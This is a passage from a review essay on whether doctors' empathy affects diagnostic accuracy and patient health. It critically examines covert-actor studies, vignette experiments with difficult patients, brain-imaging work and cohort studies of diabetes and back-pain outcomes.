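*Empathy Is a Protective Factor of Burnout in Physicians* cites research by Roter and colleagues on non-verbal cues. Patients hint at private matters through posture and gesture before putting them into words, and they reveal more clinical details to doctors who respond to these cues non-verbally. This fits the disclosure explanation well, but revealing more does not necessarily improve the diagnosis.

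There is less evidence about interruptions. Nearly 30% of the patients in Xi'an were interrupted, and Su and colleagues suggest that interrupted patients could not fully describe their symptoms, which may be one reason for the poor care they found. They did not test this explanation.

Covert actors are a bad way to study what patients disclose. The actors in Xi'an had a scripted answer to any question a doctor was likely to ask, so a rude doctor who asked the right question learned as much as a kind one. A real patient might have told the rude doctor less. This method measures diagnosis best, but it leaves out disclosure, the main way empathy is supposed to improve diagnosis. If kindness does get patients to talk, these studies will understate its value.

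### Hints about a patient's life

In a 2010 study, Weiner and his colleagues used 399 covert visits to examine how doctors respond to patients' hints, according to Moyer's *Patients' life circumstances an important factor in care* (2010). Eight actors presented four cases to 111 internists in Chicago and Milwaukee. In each visit, the actor gave one hint of a medical complication and one of a problem in the patient's life. In the asthma case, the medical hint was a cough at night, and the other was the remark "Boy, it's been tough since I lost my job" (Medical Xpress, 2010). In some versions of the script, the man had lost his health insurance and couldn't afford his medication, and in others there was no problem behind the hints.

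Doctors followed up 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the hints about patients' lives. When neither hint reflected a real problem, 73% of treatment plans were error-free. That share fell to 38% when there was a hidden medical complication, 22% when there was a hidden problem in the patient's life, and 9% when there were both.

These figures are about treatment plans, so they only partly reflect diagnosis. A doctor can correctly diagnose asthma and still miss why it is out of control. Weiner wrote in a 2021 review that doctors who overlooked the man's job loss often prescribed more medication, ordered lung function tests or referred him to a specialist. A cheaper generic drug would have solved the problem. The rates also don't show how common such errors are in ordinary practice, because the researchers built an opportunity for error into every visit.

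The figures allow a rough check on whether attention to a patient's life distracts doctors from the medicine. A medical complication alone reduced the share of error-free plans from 73% to 38%, and a life problem alone reduced it to 22%. If doctors' success with one were unrelated to their success with the other, about 11% of plans (73% × 38/73 × 22/73) would have been error-free when both were present. The actual figure was 9%, and with roughly 100 visits of each type, that difference could easily be chance. A strong trade-off would probably have pushed the figure lower, but a weak one wouldn't show up in so few visits.

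An earlier pilot study with 54 clinicians, *Evaluating Physician Performance at Individualizing Care* (2007), looked at why doctors made errors. According to *Defining and Exposing Contextual Errors in Medical Decision Making*, a summary of the project, every medical error came from failing to elicit critical information, so clinicians who obtained the medical facts used them. This is the best support for the idea that a fuller history leads to better medical decisions. But 56% of the errors involving patients' life circumstances came from failing to use information that the clinician already had. For example, a patient may tell a kind doctor that he has lost his job and still be prescribed a drug he can't afford.

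### What real patients volunteered

In *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (2013), Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues studied real patients, who could decide what to reveal. At two clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, 774 patients agreed to carry hidden recorders into appointments with 139 residents. The residents had consented to this but didn't know which patients were recording. The researchers found 548 warning signs, such as missed appointments or worsening diabetes, and the residents asked about 32% of them.

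A relevant life circumstance came to light in 208 cases, sometimes because the patient mentioned it without being asked. The published counts give a minimum for how often this happened. For example, residents asked about 21 missed appointments but learned of a relevant circumstance behind 30, so patients must have volunteered at least nine. Adding the same differences for the other warning signs brings the minimum to 37 of the 208 cases, or 18%.

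So real patients do offer important facts that nobody asked for. The crucial question is whether they offer more to kinder doctors. This study can't show that because the researchers coded what residents asked and planned, not how warmly they spoke.

Using the information seemed to help. When the plan took the patient's circumstances into account, the original problem improved within nine months in 71% of cases, compared with 46% when it didn't. This may be partly because problems that are easy to plan around are also easier to solve. According to Weiner's review, a later study of 4,496 recordings had similar results, with one more problem improving for every six plans that doctors adapted to the patient's circumstances.

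### Does patient-centered talk predict a better plan?

Weiner's group also used the 399 covert visits to test whether doctors who talked in a more patient-centered way made better plans. They used the Roter Interaction Analysis System, which sorts everything said in a consultation into categories. *Modifications to the Roter Interaction Analysis System (RIAS) coding scheme* describes 40 categories, divided into socioemotional talk, such as expressions of concern, and talk about the task. The researchers judged each plan in the doctor's notes by whether it solved the patient's problem, and compared this with the coding results.

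None of the measures of patient-centered communication distinguished visits with a suitable plan from visits without one. The researchers argue, plausibly, that the coding system misses what matters. When a patient says that he has lost his job, "I'm sorry to hear that" counts as concern, while "Can you still afford your inhaler?" counts as one question among dozens, even though it is the one that would change the treatment. But the researchers had reasons to prefer this explanation, since they had developed a rival way of assessing doctors and two of them owned a consulting company in the field. Alternatively, a patient-centered manner may do little to improve the plan.

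The Roter result helps make sense of the Xi'an study, in which Su and colleagues gave most of their points for questions and examinations relevant to the disease and found that the score predicted correct diagnoses. The Roter system classifies talk regardless of whether it addresses the patient's particular problem, and it predicted nothing about the plan. The comparison is loose because one study looked at diagnoses and the other at plans, but it suggests that asking the right question matters more than sounding concerned. The Roter result also gives no sign that doctors who sounded more concerned made worse plans.

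### The cost in tests and time

Epstein and colleagues found less testing among the more patient-centered doctors in Rochester, as might happen if kind doctors reassured patients instead of investigating their symptoms. They rated the doctors' communication from recordings of the actors' visits and compared the scores with insurance claims for the doctors' real patients in the late 1990s. The third of doctors with the lowest communication scores spent 11.0% more on diagnostic tests than the others (95% confidence interval 4.5% to 17.8%) and 3.5% more on care overall.

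Epstein and colleagues suggest that patients who trust their doctor put less pressure on the doctor to order tests. Fewer tests would be a benefit if the omitted ones were unnecessary, but could also mean missed diagnoses. The study didn't measure whether diagnoses were correct, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the reduction in testing affected the quality of care.

In Xi'an, better communication went with higher spending instead. The way Su and colleagues built their score explains part of this link, but not the unnecessary drugs. They think doctors' financial interests might explain those. Part of the staff's pay at the Xi'an health centers depended on the center's total income, which may have encouraged doctors to prescribe more. Doctors who communicate well are perhaps also better at persuading patients to accept an extra prescription.

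The clearest drawback of good communication is that visits take longer. In Rochester, visits averaged 18.8 minutes with the least patient-centered third of doctors, 19.6 with the middle third and 22.8 with the most patient-centered third. In eight hours, a doctor could see about 25 patients at 18.8 minutes each, or 21 at 22.8 minutes. In Xi'an, where visits averaged six minutes, a communication score one standard deviation higher was associated with about one more minute. Each additional point for understanding the whole person was associated with 1.6 more minutes but had no clear link with correct diagnosis.

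Weiner's review is more encouraging, since doctors in the covert visits who fitted the plan to the patient's circumstances took no longer on average than those who didn't. Asking about the hint added time early in the visit but saved about as much later, because the doctor didn't go on to discuss treatments the patient didn't need. These results are compatible with the ones from Rochester, because one well-chosen question can save as much time as it takes, while a patient-centered style throughout the visit probably adds a few minutes.

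Those minutes may matter most where consultations are shortest. In the rural Chinese clinics, an extra four minutes would have more than doubled the average consultation. A doctor who wanted to be kinder without falling behind schedule would have to cut something else, possibly questions about symptoms. That could make her less accurate, even if kinder doctors are generally more accurate. To test this, researchers would have to fix the length of the consultation and vary the doctor's manner, which none of these studies did.

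## Experiments on emotion, attention and how competent a warm doctor seems

The best reason to expect a trade-off is that attention is limited. When a patient is weeping or shouting, a doctor who attends to the patient's feelings has less attention left for the clinical findings, so she may overlook one or fail to see how two of them fit together. The ideal of detached concern rests partly on this argument.

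If the argument is right, accuracy should fall even when the doctor spends just as long on the case, because she uses that time differently. She should remember more about how the patient behaved and less about his symptoms. Accuracy should also fall more in complex cases, since simple ones leave her attention to spare.

Experiments with vignettes can show only whether attending to feelings makes a doctor's diagnoses less accurate. Because they leave out history-taking, they can't show whether the doctor makes up for any lost accuracy by learning more from the patient, as Halpern expects.

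### Two experiments with difficult patients

Mamede and colleagues in Rotterdam tested part of this argument on diagnosis in *Why patients' disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning* (2016). They asked 74 internal medicine residents to diagnose eight vignettes, each with two versions that gave the same clinical information but described either a neutral or a difficult patient. One difficult patient threatened the doctor and another accused the doctor of discrimination, according to Relias Media's *Why Difficult Patients Make Correct Diagnosis Less Likely*. Each resident saw four patients of each kind, and each vignette had a difficult patient for some residents and a neutral one for others, so harder diseases or weaker residents could not explain a difference in accuracy between the versions.

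On a scale from 0 to 1, the residents' average accuracy was 0.41 with difficult patients and 0.51 with neutral ones (p < .01), though they spent about the same time on both. When the researchers asked after each diagnosis what they remembered, the residents recalled a smaller share of the clinical findings for difficult patients than for neutral ones (29.8% vs. 32.5%), but a larger share of the behaviors (25.5% vs. 17.9%). Mamede and colleagues conclude that the difficult behavior took up part of the residents' mental resources, so they processed the clinical findings less well.

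The attention argument predicts this, but the memory results are weaker evidence than they look. Recall of clinical findings fell by less than three percentage points, which seems too little to explain a ten-point fall in accuracy unless the residents missed the most important findings. The residents also gave their diagnoses before the memory test. Symptoms are probably easier to remember once they fit together, so a wrong diagnosis may have caused some of the forgetting. Readers will also remember a threat better than a polite remark, however closely they read the rest of the page.

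In *Do patients' disruptive behaviours influence the accuracy of a doctor's diagnosis?* (2017), Schmidt, van Gog and colleagues gave 63 family practice residents six vignettes, three simple and three complex. The difficult patients, according to Management in Practice, a site for health professionals, were demanding or aggressive, questioned the doctor's competence, ignored advice, acted utterly helpless, or didn't expect the doctor to take them seriously. Average accuracy was 0.54 with difficult patients and 0.64 with neutral ones (p = .017). The residents liked the difficult patients less but spent about as long on them, so they weren't simply rushing.

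Difficult behavior reduced accuracy mostly in the complex cases. Mamede, who worked on both experiments, said in an interview, *Doctors Make More Mistakes When Patients Are Difficult or Disruptive* (2016), that it led to 42% more mistakes in complex cases and 6% more in simple ones. Combined with the overall averages, these figures imply that accuracy fell by about 18 points in complex cases (from 0.56 to 0.38) and about 2 points in simple ones. If the percentages describe relative falls in accuracy, the losses were about 14 and 6 points. Either result fits the attention argument, but there were only three cases of each kind, so the choice of diseases could matter a lot.

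Schmidt and colleagues asked the residents to diagnose each case quickly and then to reflect on it deliberately. Reflection raised average accuracy from 0.60 to 0.68 (p = .002), whether the patient was difficult or neutral. But it did not make up for the effect of the difficult behavior, according to Management in Practice. This fits slightly poorly with the attention argument, because if a rude remark had merely distracted the residents from some of the findings, a second look should have helped most with the rude patients. Perhaps the remark distracted them again, or perhaps they had formed a low opinion of the patient that affected how they weighed findings they had noticed.

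Mamede said in the same interview that doctors report meeting difficult patients in around 15% of outpatient consultations. If a doctor's accuracy fell by ten percentage points only with these patients, their overall accuracy would fall by about 1.5 points. That overall change would be hard to detect in a comparison between doctors, even though the ten-point fall matters to the patients concerned.

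### Is the problem emotion or dislike?

Both Rotterdam experiments varied the patient's hostility, not the doctor's empathy, and a resident who can't stop thinking about an insult isn't being empathetic. The results fit the opposite view, that poor rapport harms diagnosis, just as well. A doctor who dislikes a patient may doubt what he says or think less hard about his case, which would also do the most harm in complex cases. If poor rapport is the problem, a doctor who understood why the patient was angry would dislike him less and diagnose him better, but if attention is the problem, thinking about his anger would distract her from his symptoms and she would diagnose him worse.

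Researchers could separate the two explanations with vignettes about patients who are upset but likeable, such as a man grieving for his wife. If accuracy fell with these patients too, emotion itself would probably be the problem, but if it fell only with hostile ones, dislike would be the likelier cause. The helpless patients in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment come fairly close, but probably only about 30 residents saw each version of each vignette, too few to compare kinds of patient behavior.

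The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Mamede wants medical schools to train students to deal with these patients, and points out that an aggressive patient can be calmed. Calming a patient requires some attention to the patient's feelings, and the residents in her experiments couldn't try it because they worked from written cases. According to Medical Xpress (2016), an editorial published with the experiments recommended more reflection, teamwork and consultation, and perhaps checklists or computer-assisted diagnosis. These measures would protect the doctor's reasoning without changing the doctor's feelings about the patient.

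### Experienced doctors and irritable patients

A later experiment with more doctors did not find a loss of accuracy. In *When emergency physicians meet patients displaying irritable behaviours*, Isbell, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 134 experienced emergency physicians in the summer of 2022. In an interactive simulation, the doctors read each patient's health record, watched a filmed encounter, saw physical examination results, ordered tests and gave a diagnosis. Four actors each played one case twice, once calmly and once irritably, with identical medical details, as UMass Amherst's *It's Not Just on 'The Pitt'* explains. Each doctor saw two calm patients and two irritable ones.

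The irritable patients made the doctors angrier, more anxious and more tired, and the doctors reported less empathy for them. They also judged these patients to be worse at describing their own illness and more likely to be exaggerating their pain. But the doctors' decisions and diagnoses were no worse. About 53% of final diagnoses were correct regardless of how the patient behaved, according to epocrates' *Do irritable patients influence physician judgment?* (2026).

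| Experiment | Doctors | Cases | Accuracy with difficult patients | Accuracy with neutral or calm patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamede and colleagues | 74 internal medicine residents | 8 written vignettes | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 63 family practice residents | 6 written vignettes | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Isbell and colleagues | 134 experienced emergency physicians | 4 filmed encounters, with records and tests | about 0.53 | about 0.53 |

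The emergency physicians saw 268 patients of each kind, so this result is compatible with a true difference of up to about eight points in either direction. A ten-point loss like the one in Rotterdam looks unlikely, but a smaller loss is possible.

The disagreement has several plausible explanations. Irritability is milder than a threat or an accusation of discrimination. The emergency physicians could also order tests, so they depended less on their reading of the history. Experienced doctors may also need less attention to recognize a disease, which would leave more for an angry patient. If experience is the reason, the attention argument may hold for trainees but not for experienced doctors.

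Isbell and colleagues also came close to an experiment on empathy itself, because they changed how much of it the doctors felt. Empathy fell and accuracy stayed about the same, but anger, anxiety and fatigue also rose. Feeling less empathy may have made the doctors more accurate, while anger made them less so. The films also fixed what each patient revealed, whereas in a real emergency department a doctor who thinks a patient gives a poor history may stop asking him questions.

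Emergency staff do believe that anger puts patients at risk. In an earlier study by Isbell and others, described in PSNet's *Emotionally evocative patients in the emergency department* (2020), nurses and physicians recalled an angry encounter, a positive one and one with a patient who had a mental health condition, and they perceived greater risks to patient safety in the angry encounters. They may be right about risks other than misdiagnosis, such as an angry patient leaving before treatment, or they may have judged the risk by how unpleasant the encounter felt.

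### Evidence from brain activity

Some neuroscientists think the brain limits how well people can combine empathy with analysis. Jack, Dawson and colleagues (2012) scanned the brains of 45 students for *fMRI reveals reciprocal inhibition between social and physical cognitive domains*. The students worked on social problems, about what people in a story or film believed or felt, and mechanical problems, about how physical objects behave. They had 20 seconds to read a text or watch a clip, then 7 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question.

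Working on social problems reduced activity in brain regions associated with mechanical reasoning, and working on mechanical problems reduced activity in regions associated with social reasoning. In brain scans taken at rest, activity in one set of regions also tended to fall as activity in the other rose. Jack and colleagues conclude that physiology limits people's ability to use both kinds of thinking at once.

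If diagnosis resembles a physics puzzle, this result suggests that empathy could make doctors worse at it. That would include doctors who practise detached concern, because the students were mostly working out what other people thought or felt. Advocates of detachment had considered this kind of empathy, called cognitive empathy, safe.

But Jack and colleagues deliberately gave the students problems that mostly required only one of the two kinds of thinking. They mention other studies in which parts of both networks were active together, and suggest that those tasks may have involved both kinds. Diagnosis may well be such a task. A psychiatrist deciding whether a patient is deluded has to reason about the patient's mind to make the diagnosis.

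The students also went from one problem to the next within a few seconds, in random order, while a doctor usually has several minutes to alternate between the patient's worries and symptoms. A map of brain activity can't show how much this switching reduces accuracy, which is what matters for diagnosis.

Decety's research concerns affective empathy. Decety, Yang and Cheng (2010), in *Physicians down-regulate their pain empathy response*, recorded the electrical brain activity of 15 internal medicine physicians and 15 people of similar age and education with no medical experience. Both groups looked at pictures of a needle pricking, or a cotton swab touching, someone's mouth, hand or foot.

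In people without medical experience, the brain responded differently to the needle and the swab after about 120 milliseconds, and again after nearly 400. Researchers associate the early response with automatically sharing another person's feeling and the later one with evaluating it. The physicians showed neither difference. They rated the pain at 3.3 on a ten-point scale and the other group rated it at 6.6, although the two groups scored about the same on general empathy questionnaires.

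Decety and colleagues suggest that this dampened response frees up mental capacity for helping the patient. That is plausible, but they didn't measure spare capacity, and the physicians had no difficult task to use it on. Both groups occasionally pressed a button to report whether a picture had shown pain, and they did this correctly. The researchers acknowledge that the physicians may also have reacted less because needles are so familiar to them.

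A dampened response could make diagnosis worse. Decety and colleagues warn that doctors may underestimate how much pain a patient is in, and severe pain can be an important clue. It isn't clear whether these physicians underestimated it, because nobody knew how much the needle pricks hurt. Decety and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people who consciously suppress their emotions communicate less well and remember less social information. If so, a doctor who has to work at staying detached may take up some of the attention that detachment is supposed to free.

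### What a direct test would require

None of these experiments made doctors more empathetic and then scored their diagnoses. Soh, Mullikin and colleagues (2025), in *Engaged curiosity*, studied naturally occurring differences. Nineteen internal medicine physicians at US military hospitals and a military medical school each worked through simulated cases of diabetes and angina. After writing down their diagnosis and plan for a case, they thought aloud while watching the recording. The researchers searched the transcripts for engaged curiosity, the attitude Halpern recommends.

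They found 44 instances from 16 of the physicians. Of these, 38 came from cases with an added complication, such as a patient who spoke little English and questioned the doctor's credentials. This partly supports Halpern's view that such curiosity matters most in difficult encounters. But physicians who showed it did not score significantly higher or lower on clinical reasoning than the rest.

This result is weak evidence either way. With 19 physicians, the study could have detected only a very large difference. The researchers also counted remarks such as "I would be concerned about heart disease until proven otherwise", which expresses worry about a disease more than interest in how the patient feels. If many of the 44 instances were like this, the study was mostly comparing physicians who voiced clinical suspicions with those who kept them to themselves.

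A better experiment would be fairly easy to design, but it would need to be large. Doctors could diagnose half of a set of cases as usual and imagine how the patient feels before diagnosing the other half, with the same time limit for both. If doctors get about half of the cases right, researchers would need roughly 390 doctors, diagnosing eight cases each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point change in accuracy. That is more than 3,000 diagnoses, while the three experiments with difficult patients each collected fewer than 600.

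### Why a kind doctor seems competent

Patients usually can't check a doctor's diagnosis, so they have to judge her competence from other signs, including her manner. As a result, they might not notice if her kindness made her less accurate.

Psychologists had some reason to think that warmth would make a doctor seem less competent. In *Empathic nonverbal behavior increases ratings of both warmth and competence*, Kraft-Todd, Reinero and colleagues (2017) review research in which people treat the two qualities as alternatives. For example, people tend to see nonprofit organizations as warm and businesses as competent. People are most likely to think this way when they compare two people or groups, or when someone of higher status makes them feel inferior. They also play down their own competence to seem warm.

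Kraft-Todd and colleagues tested this by asking 1,377 people in the United States, recruited online, to imagine being a patient. Each person saw six photographs of a doctor, along with lines from a conversation about test results and an operation. In the empathetic version, the doctor made eye contact, sat at the patient's level with no barrier between them, had an open posture, touched the patient and looked concerned. In the other version, the same doctor did the opposite. The words were the same in both versions.

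On five-point scales, participants rated the empathetic doctor 3.73 for warmth on average and the unempathetic one 2.28. For competence, the averages were 3.64 and 3.21. The difference in competence is much smaller, but it is still more than half a standard deviation, and it favors the empathetic doctor, which is the opposite of a trade-off. Wearing a white coat made no significant difference to either rating.

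Each participant saw only one doctor, so nobody could compare a warm doctor with a cold one. People are especially likely to treat warmth and competence as alternatives when they make that comparison. The participants also looked at photographs for about a minute and had no illness of their own to worry about. Real patients choosing between two surgeons might judge differently.

Still, the doctors in the two versions said exactly the same things, so participants had no evidence that one knew more medicine than the other. Kraft-Todd and colleagues suggest that a halo effect may have been strong enough to hide any influence of the white coat. Alternatively, people may regard kindness as part of being a good doctor, in which case they could reasonably rate a warm doctor as more competent without judging the doctor's diagnostic skill. The competence scale included how intelligent the doctor seemed,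 and the researchers did not separate medical skill from skill with people.

Patients may therefore be unable to tell a kind, accurate doctor from a kind, inaccurate one. If attending to feelings did make a doctor less accurate, patients might even rate her as more competent than before. But no one in this experiment saw a doctor make a mistake, so an obvious error might still outweigh a kind manner.

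## Empathy and patients' health in cohorts and trials

Many researchers have studied whether empathetic doctors have healthier patients, not whether they make better diagnoses. Patients care more about their health than about any exam score, and laboratory tests can measure parts of it without relying on anyone's opinion of the doctor. But health is only an indirect measure of diagnostic accuracy, because a doctor's empathy could make her patients healthier while her diagnoses stayed the same or got worse.

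For example, suppose a reserved doctor diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, and half of those 80 follow the treatment and recover, for a total of 40 recoveries. She then becomes warmer and makes four fewer correct diagnoses as a result, but 60% of the remaining 76 patients follow the treatment and recover, or about 46 people. Her warmth has increased recoveries while reducing correct diagnoses, so a conclusion about whether it helps depends on which of the two is counted.

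### Trust, adherence and expectation

Empathy could improve health by making patients trust their doctor, which may make them more willing to take the drugs she prescribes. In the interviews for *Exploring patient views of empathic optimistic communication for osteoarthritis in primary care*, patients said that a clinician's empathy helped them trust her. After watching a film of an empathic clinician, one patient said "you felt you could talk to her". In the Canadian data, patients of doctors with better communication scores were less likely to stop taking a new blood-pressure drug.

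*Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* (Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues, 2017) pooled 47 studies with 34,817 participants. Trust correlated .57 with patients' satisfaction and .14 with health behaviors that patients reported, such as taking their medication. Its correlation with objective measures such as blood pressure was −.02 (95% confidence interval −.08 to .03), so there was no sign that patients who trusted their doctor were physically healthier.

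Trust could still improve health a little by making patients more likely to take their medication, but the effect would weaken at each step. If trust correlates .14 with taking medication, and taking medication correlates .20 with blood pressure, then trust should correlate only about .03 with blood pressure. The pooled studies can't quite exclude an effect that small, but it couldn't produce large differences in health between one doctor's patients and another's.

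Patients may also feel better because they expect to. *Healing in a Social Context* summarizes Di Blasi and others' 2001 review of 25 trials, most of poor quality. None varied warmth alone. In four, practitioners combined warmth with information about the illness or treatment, and their patients seemed to do better than those who were treated neutrally. Di Blasi and others concluded that practitioners who were friendly and told patients they would soon be better were more effective than formal or uncertain ones.

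Reassurance of this kind doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis. If a confident doctor can ease back pain by promising that it will pass, she can presumably do so for a while even when she is wrong about the cause. The common cold is a less serious case, since it usually clears up without treatment. According to *Shared decision making*, a review of research on asthma care, a 2009 study found that patients who gave their clinician top marks for empathy had milder and shorter colds. Better diagnosis probably doesn't explain this, but people with mild colds may have given higher marks because they were in a better mood when they filled in the questionnaire.

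### Blood tests and emergencies in people with diabetes

The best-known evidence on physical health comes from research on diabetes. Hojat, Louis and colleagues, in *Physicians' Empathy and Clinical Outcomes for Diabetic Patients* (2011), studied 891 patients of 29 family doctors at one practice in Philadelphia. The doctors rated their own empathy on the Jefferson Scale. The researchers divided the doctors into thirds by score and looked up each patient's latest results for LDL cholesterol and for hemoglobin A1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months.

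Blood sugar was under good control (A1c below 7%) in 56% of the high-scoring doctors' patients, 49% of the middle group's and 40% of the low scorers'. For cholesterol, the figures were 59%, 53% and 44%. After adjustment for the doctor's and patient's age and sex and the patient's insurance, the odds of good control for each test were 80% higher with a high-scoring doctor than with a low-scoring one.

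Like Halpern, Hojat and colleagues suggest that patients tell an empathetic doctor more, and that this improves both diagnosis and adherence. Their study can't test the claim about diagnosis, because it included only patients who already had diabetes on their billing record. It tests how well doctors and patients managed a disease they knew about.

The study has several weaknesses even as evidence about management. Its main comparison is between nine doctors and ten, but the statistical tests treated every patient as a separate observation. If differences between doctors account for 5% of the variation in blood-sugar control, the true uncertainty is about one and a half times the figure used in the tests. The gap between 56% and 40% would still be unlikely to be due to chance (p of about .02), but it would be borderline if those differences account for 10% of the variation.

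The high scorers also had fewer diabetic patients in the study, about 23 each compared with 40 for the low scorers. Hojat and colleagues wondered whether those doctors spent more time with each patient. If they did, the extra time may have helped, regardless of the doctor's empathy. The researchers didn't adjust for how severe each patient's diabetes was.

These appear to be the same 29 doctors as in the 2010 Philadelphia survey, in which patients gave similar ratings to doctors who rated their own empathy high and those who rated it low. If patients hardly noticed which doctors were more empathetic, it is hard to see how empathy could have affected their blood sugar so much. Perhaps conscientious doctors both give the approved answers on a questionnaire and follow up abnormal test results.

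In a much larger study in Parma, Italy, Del Canale and others compared the Jefferson scores of 242 primary care doctors with the 2009 records of their 20,961 diabetic patients, according to the American College of Physicians' summary, *Physician empathy associated with outcomes for diabetes patients* (2012). The rate of acute metabolic complications, such as diabetic ketoacidosis and coma, was 4.0 per 1,000 patients for high-scoring doctors, 7.1 for the middle group and 6.5 for low scorers. In the adjusted analysis, the odds of a complication were 41% lower with high scorers than with low scorers (95% confidence interval 5% to 63%).

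A missed insulin dose can cause this kind of emergency, so adherence is a plausible explanation. The outcome is also serious, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the doctor. But these emergencies are rare. The published rates imply between 84 and 149 in the whole cohort, and the difference between high and low scorers was 2.5 patients in every 1,000. Patients of doctors with middling scores also did no better than patients of low scorers, though they should have if the benefit rose steadily with empathy.

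The two studies also used different score ranges for "high" and "low" empathy. In Parma, the high group scored 112 to 137, according to MedEsthetics' *more empathy better outcomes*, while in Philadelphia the low group scored 103 to 117. A doctor who scored 115 would have been in the high group in Parma but the low group in Philadelphia. The difference may reflect the translation or how Italian doctors answer questionnaires, but it makes it harder to treat the second study as confirming the first.

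Chaitoff, Rothberg and colleagues (2018), in *Physician Empathy Is Not Associated with Laboratory Outcomes in Diabetes*, tried to replicate the Philadelphia study with 4,176 patients and 51 primary care doctors at the Cleveland Clinic. They used the same questionnaire and the same two blood tests, and found no association between empathy and either test result. The estimate for A1c was −0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.02). Given the number of patients, this is probably the change for a difference of about ten points on the Jefferson Scale. If so, the gap of about 21 points between the top and bottom groups in Philadelphia would go with an A1c at most about 0.08 percentage points lower, which is too small to matter to a patient.

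| | Philadelphia | Parma | Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 29 | 242 | 51 |
| Patients with diabetes | 891 | 20,961 | 4,176 |
| Outcome | A1c and LDL cholesterol | Acute metabolic complications | A1c and LDL cholesterol |
| Adjusted for patients' other illnesses | No | Not among the reported factors | Yes |
| Result for high-scoring doctors | Odds of good control 80% higher than with low scorers | Odds of a complication 41% lower than with low scorers | No association |

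In their letter *Physician Empathy and Diabetes Outcomes*, Hojat, Maio and colleagues (2019) gave several reasons why the Cleveland result might differ. Chaitoff and colleagues had used the Philadelphia cut-offs, which divided the Cleveland doctors into groups of unequal size. Most of the Cleveland doctors were internists, not family doctors. The Cleveland Clinic is known for its mandatory communication training. The Cleveland patients were also healthier and better off. In Cleveland, 8.5% of patients had an A1c above 9%, compared with 20% in Philadelphia, and 2.2% were on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes, compared with 12%.

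The last point is the strongest, because patients whose blood sugar is already under control have less to gain from a better doctor. But 8.5% of the Cleveland patients is about 355 people, roughly twice the 181 in Philadelphia, and there was no association among patients with poorly controlled diabetes either. The objection about cut-offs doesn't apply to an analysis that uses each doctor's exact score, and the Cleveland doctors filled in the questionnaire before they took the training.

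On blood tests, the Cleveland result deserves more weight than Hojat's. The Cleveland study had more doctors and nearly five times as many patients, and its statistical model adjusted for other illnesses and for differences between doctors. Its researchers also had no stake in the questionnaire, whereas Hojat created it. Hojat and colleagues disclose that his university earns money from it, though he gets no direct financial benefit. The Cleveland study did not count emergencies, so it does not test the Parma result. That result is interesting and the study is worth repeating, but its pattern is odd and nobody has repeated it yet.

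All three studies used doctors' ratings of their own empathy, which are a poor guide to what patients notice. The Cleveland result therefore doesn't show that noticeable empathy has no effect on diabetes, and the other two studies are weak evidence that it does.

### When patients rate both the doctor and their own health

Asking patients to rate the doctor avoids that problem but creates another. *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes* (Licciardone, Tran and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,470 US adults with chronic low back pain for a year. Patients rated their doctor on the CARE measure at the start, then reported their pain, disability and quality of life every three months. The researchers classed the 1,133 patients who gave a score of 30 or more out of 50 as having a "very empathic" doctor, and the other 337 as having a "slightly empathic" one.

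Patients with very empathic doctors did better on every measure. Their average pain over the year was 6.3 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for the others, after adjustment for education, smoking, other illnesses and much else. Their average disability score was 14.9 on a scale from 0 to 24, compared with 16.8 for the others.

The comparison is weakened because the same patients rated their doctor's empathy and reported their own pain. Someone who is depressed or worn out by pain may rate the doctor lower and report more pain, even if the doctor is no less kind than others. Patients with slightly empathic doctors were more likely to have a history of depression (62% vs. 55%). The researchers adjusted for the number of illnesses each patient had, counting depression as one, but no adjustment can fully account for a gloomy outlook.

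The usual remedy is to adjust for how much pain patients had at the start. Licciardone and colleagues chose not to, because patients who had seen a kind doctor for years might already have benefited, and the adjustment would hide that benefit. Their reason is fair, but without the adjustment the study can't show whether the empathy or the lower pain came first. If the doctors' empathy was still helping, the gap in pain might have grown over the year, but it did not grow significantly. That result fits equally well with a long-standing benefit that had leveled off and with pain having affected how patients saw their doctors. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out the second explanation.

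The paper reports that empathy was more strongly associated with good outcomes than opioids or back surgery were. The comparison is unfair because doctors mostly give opioids and surgery to patients who are already doing badly. For the same reason, the finding that patients on opioids reported more pain than the others doesn't show that opioids cause pain.

The 0.4-point difference in pain is also small. Bishop, Becque and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners*, took about one point as the smallest difference that matters to patients. Licciardone and colleagues call their differences "clinically relevant" because they exceeded a fifth of a standard deviation, a lower threshold based on a statistical rule of thumb.

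*Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, a 2026 study that also covered in-person visits, shows more clearly how much one questionnaire can inflate an association. Among patients seen in person, the odds of being satisfied were 36 times as high for those who gave their doctor a high CARE score as for those who gave a low one. Medical treatments almost never produce odds ratios that large, so the two scores probably measured much the same thing, as in the 2010 Philadelphia survey.

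A better design has patients rate their doctor's empathy and then measures an outcome that patients don't report themselves, such as death. *Association Between Primary Care Practitioner Empathy* covers 628 people in England who had recently learned they had type 2 diabetes, of whom 132 died during follow-up. Compared with the third of patients who gave the lowest empathy scores, the middle third had a 51% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 12% to 73%). The top third had a 40% lower risk, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Patients who gave higher scores also had fewer heart attacks and strokes, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

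A link with death is stronger evidence than a link with self-reported pain, because a patient's mood can't directly change whether a death is recorded. But patients who are already frail may be harder to please or have more frustrating appointments, and they would die sooner anyway. As in Parma, the risk of death doesn't fall steadily as empathy rises. Again, everyone in the study already had a diagnosis.

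### What the pooled trials found

In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients see a clinician with extra training in communication, so frail or gloomy patients should be spread evenly across both groups. Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2014) pooled 13 such trials in *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes*. They excluded trials in which one group had longer consultations, so extra time shouldn't explain the results. They counted only measures of health such as pain, weight and blood pressure, not outcomes such as satisfaction.

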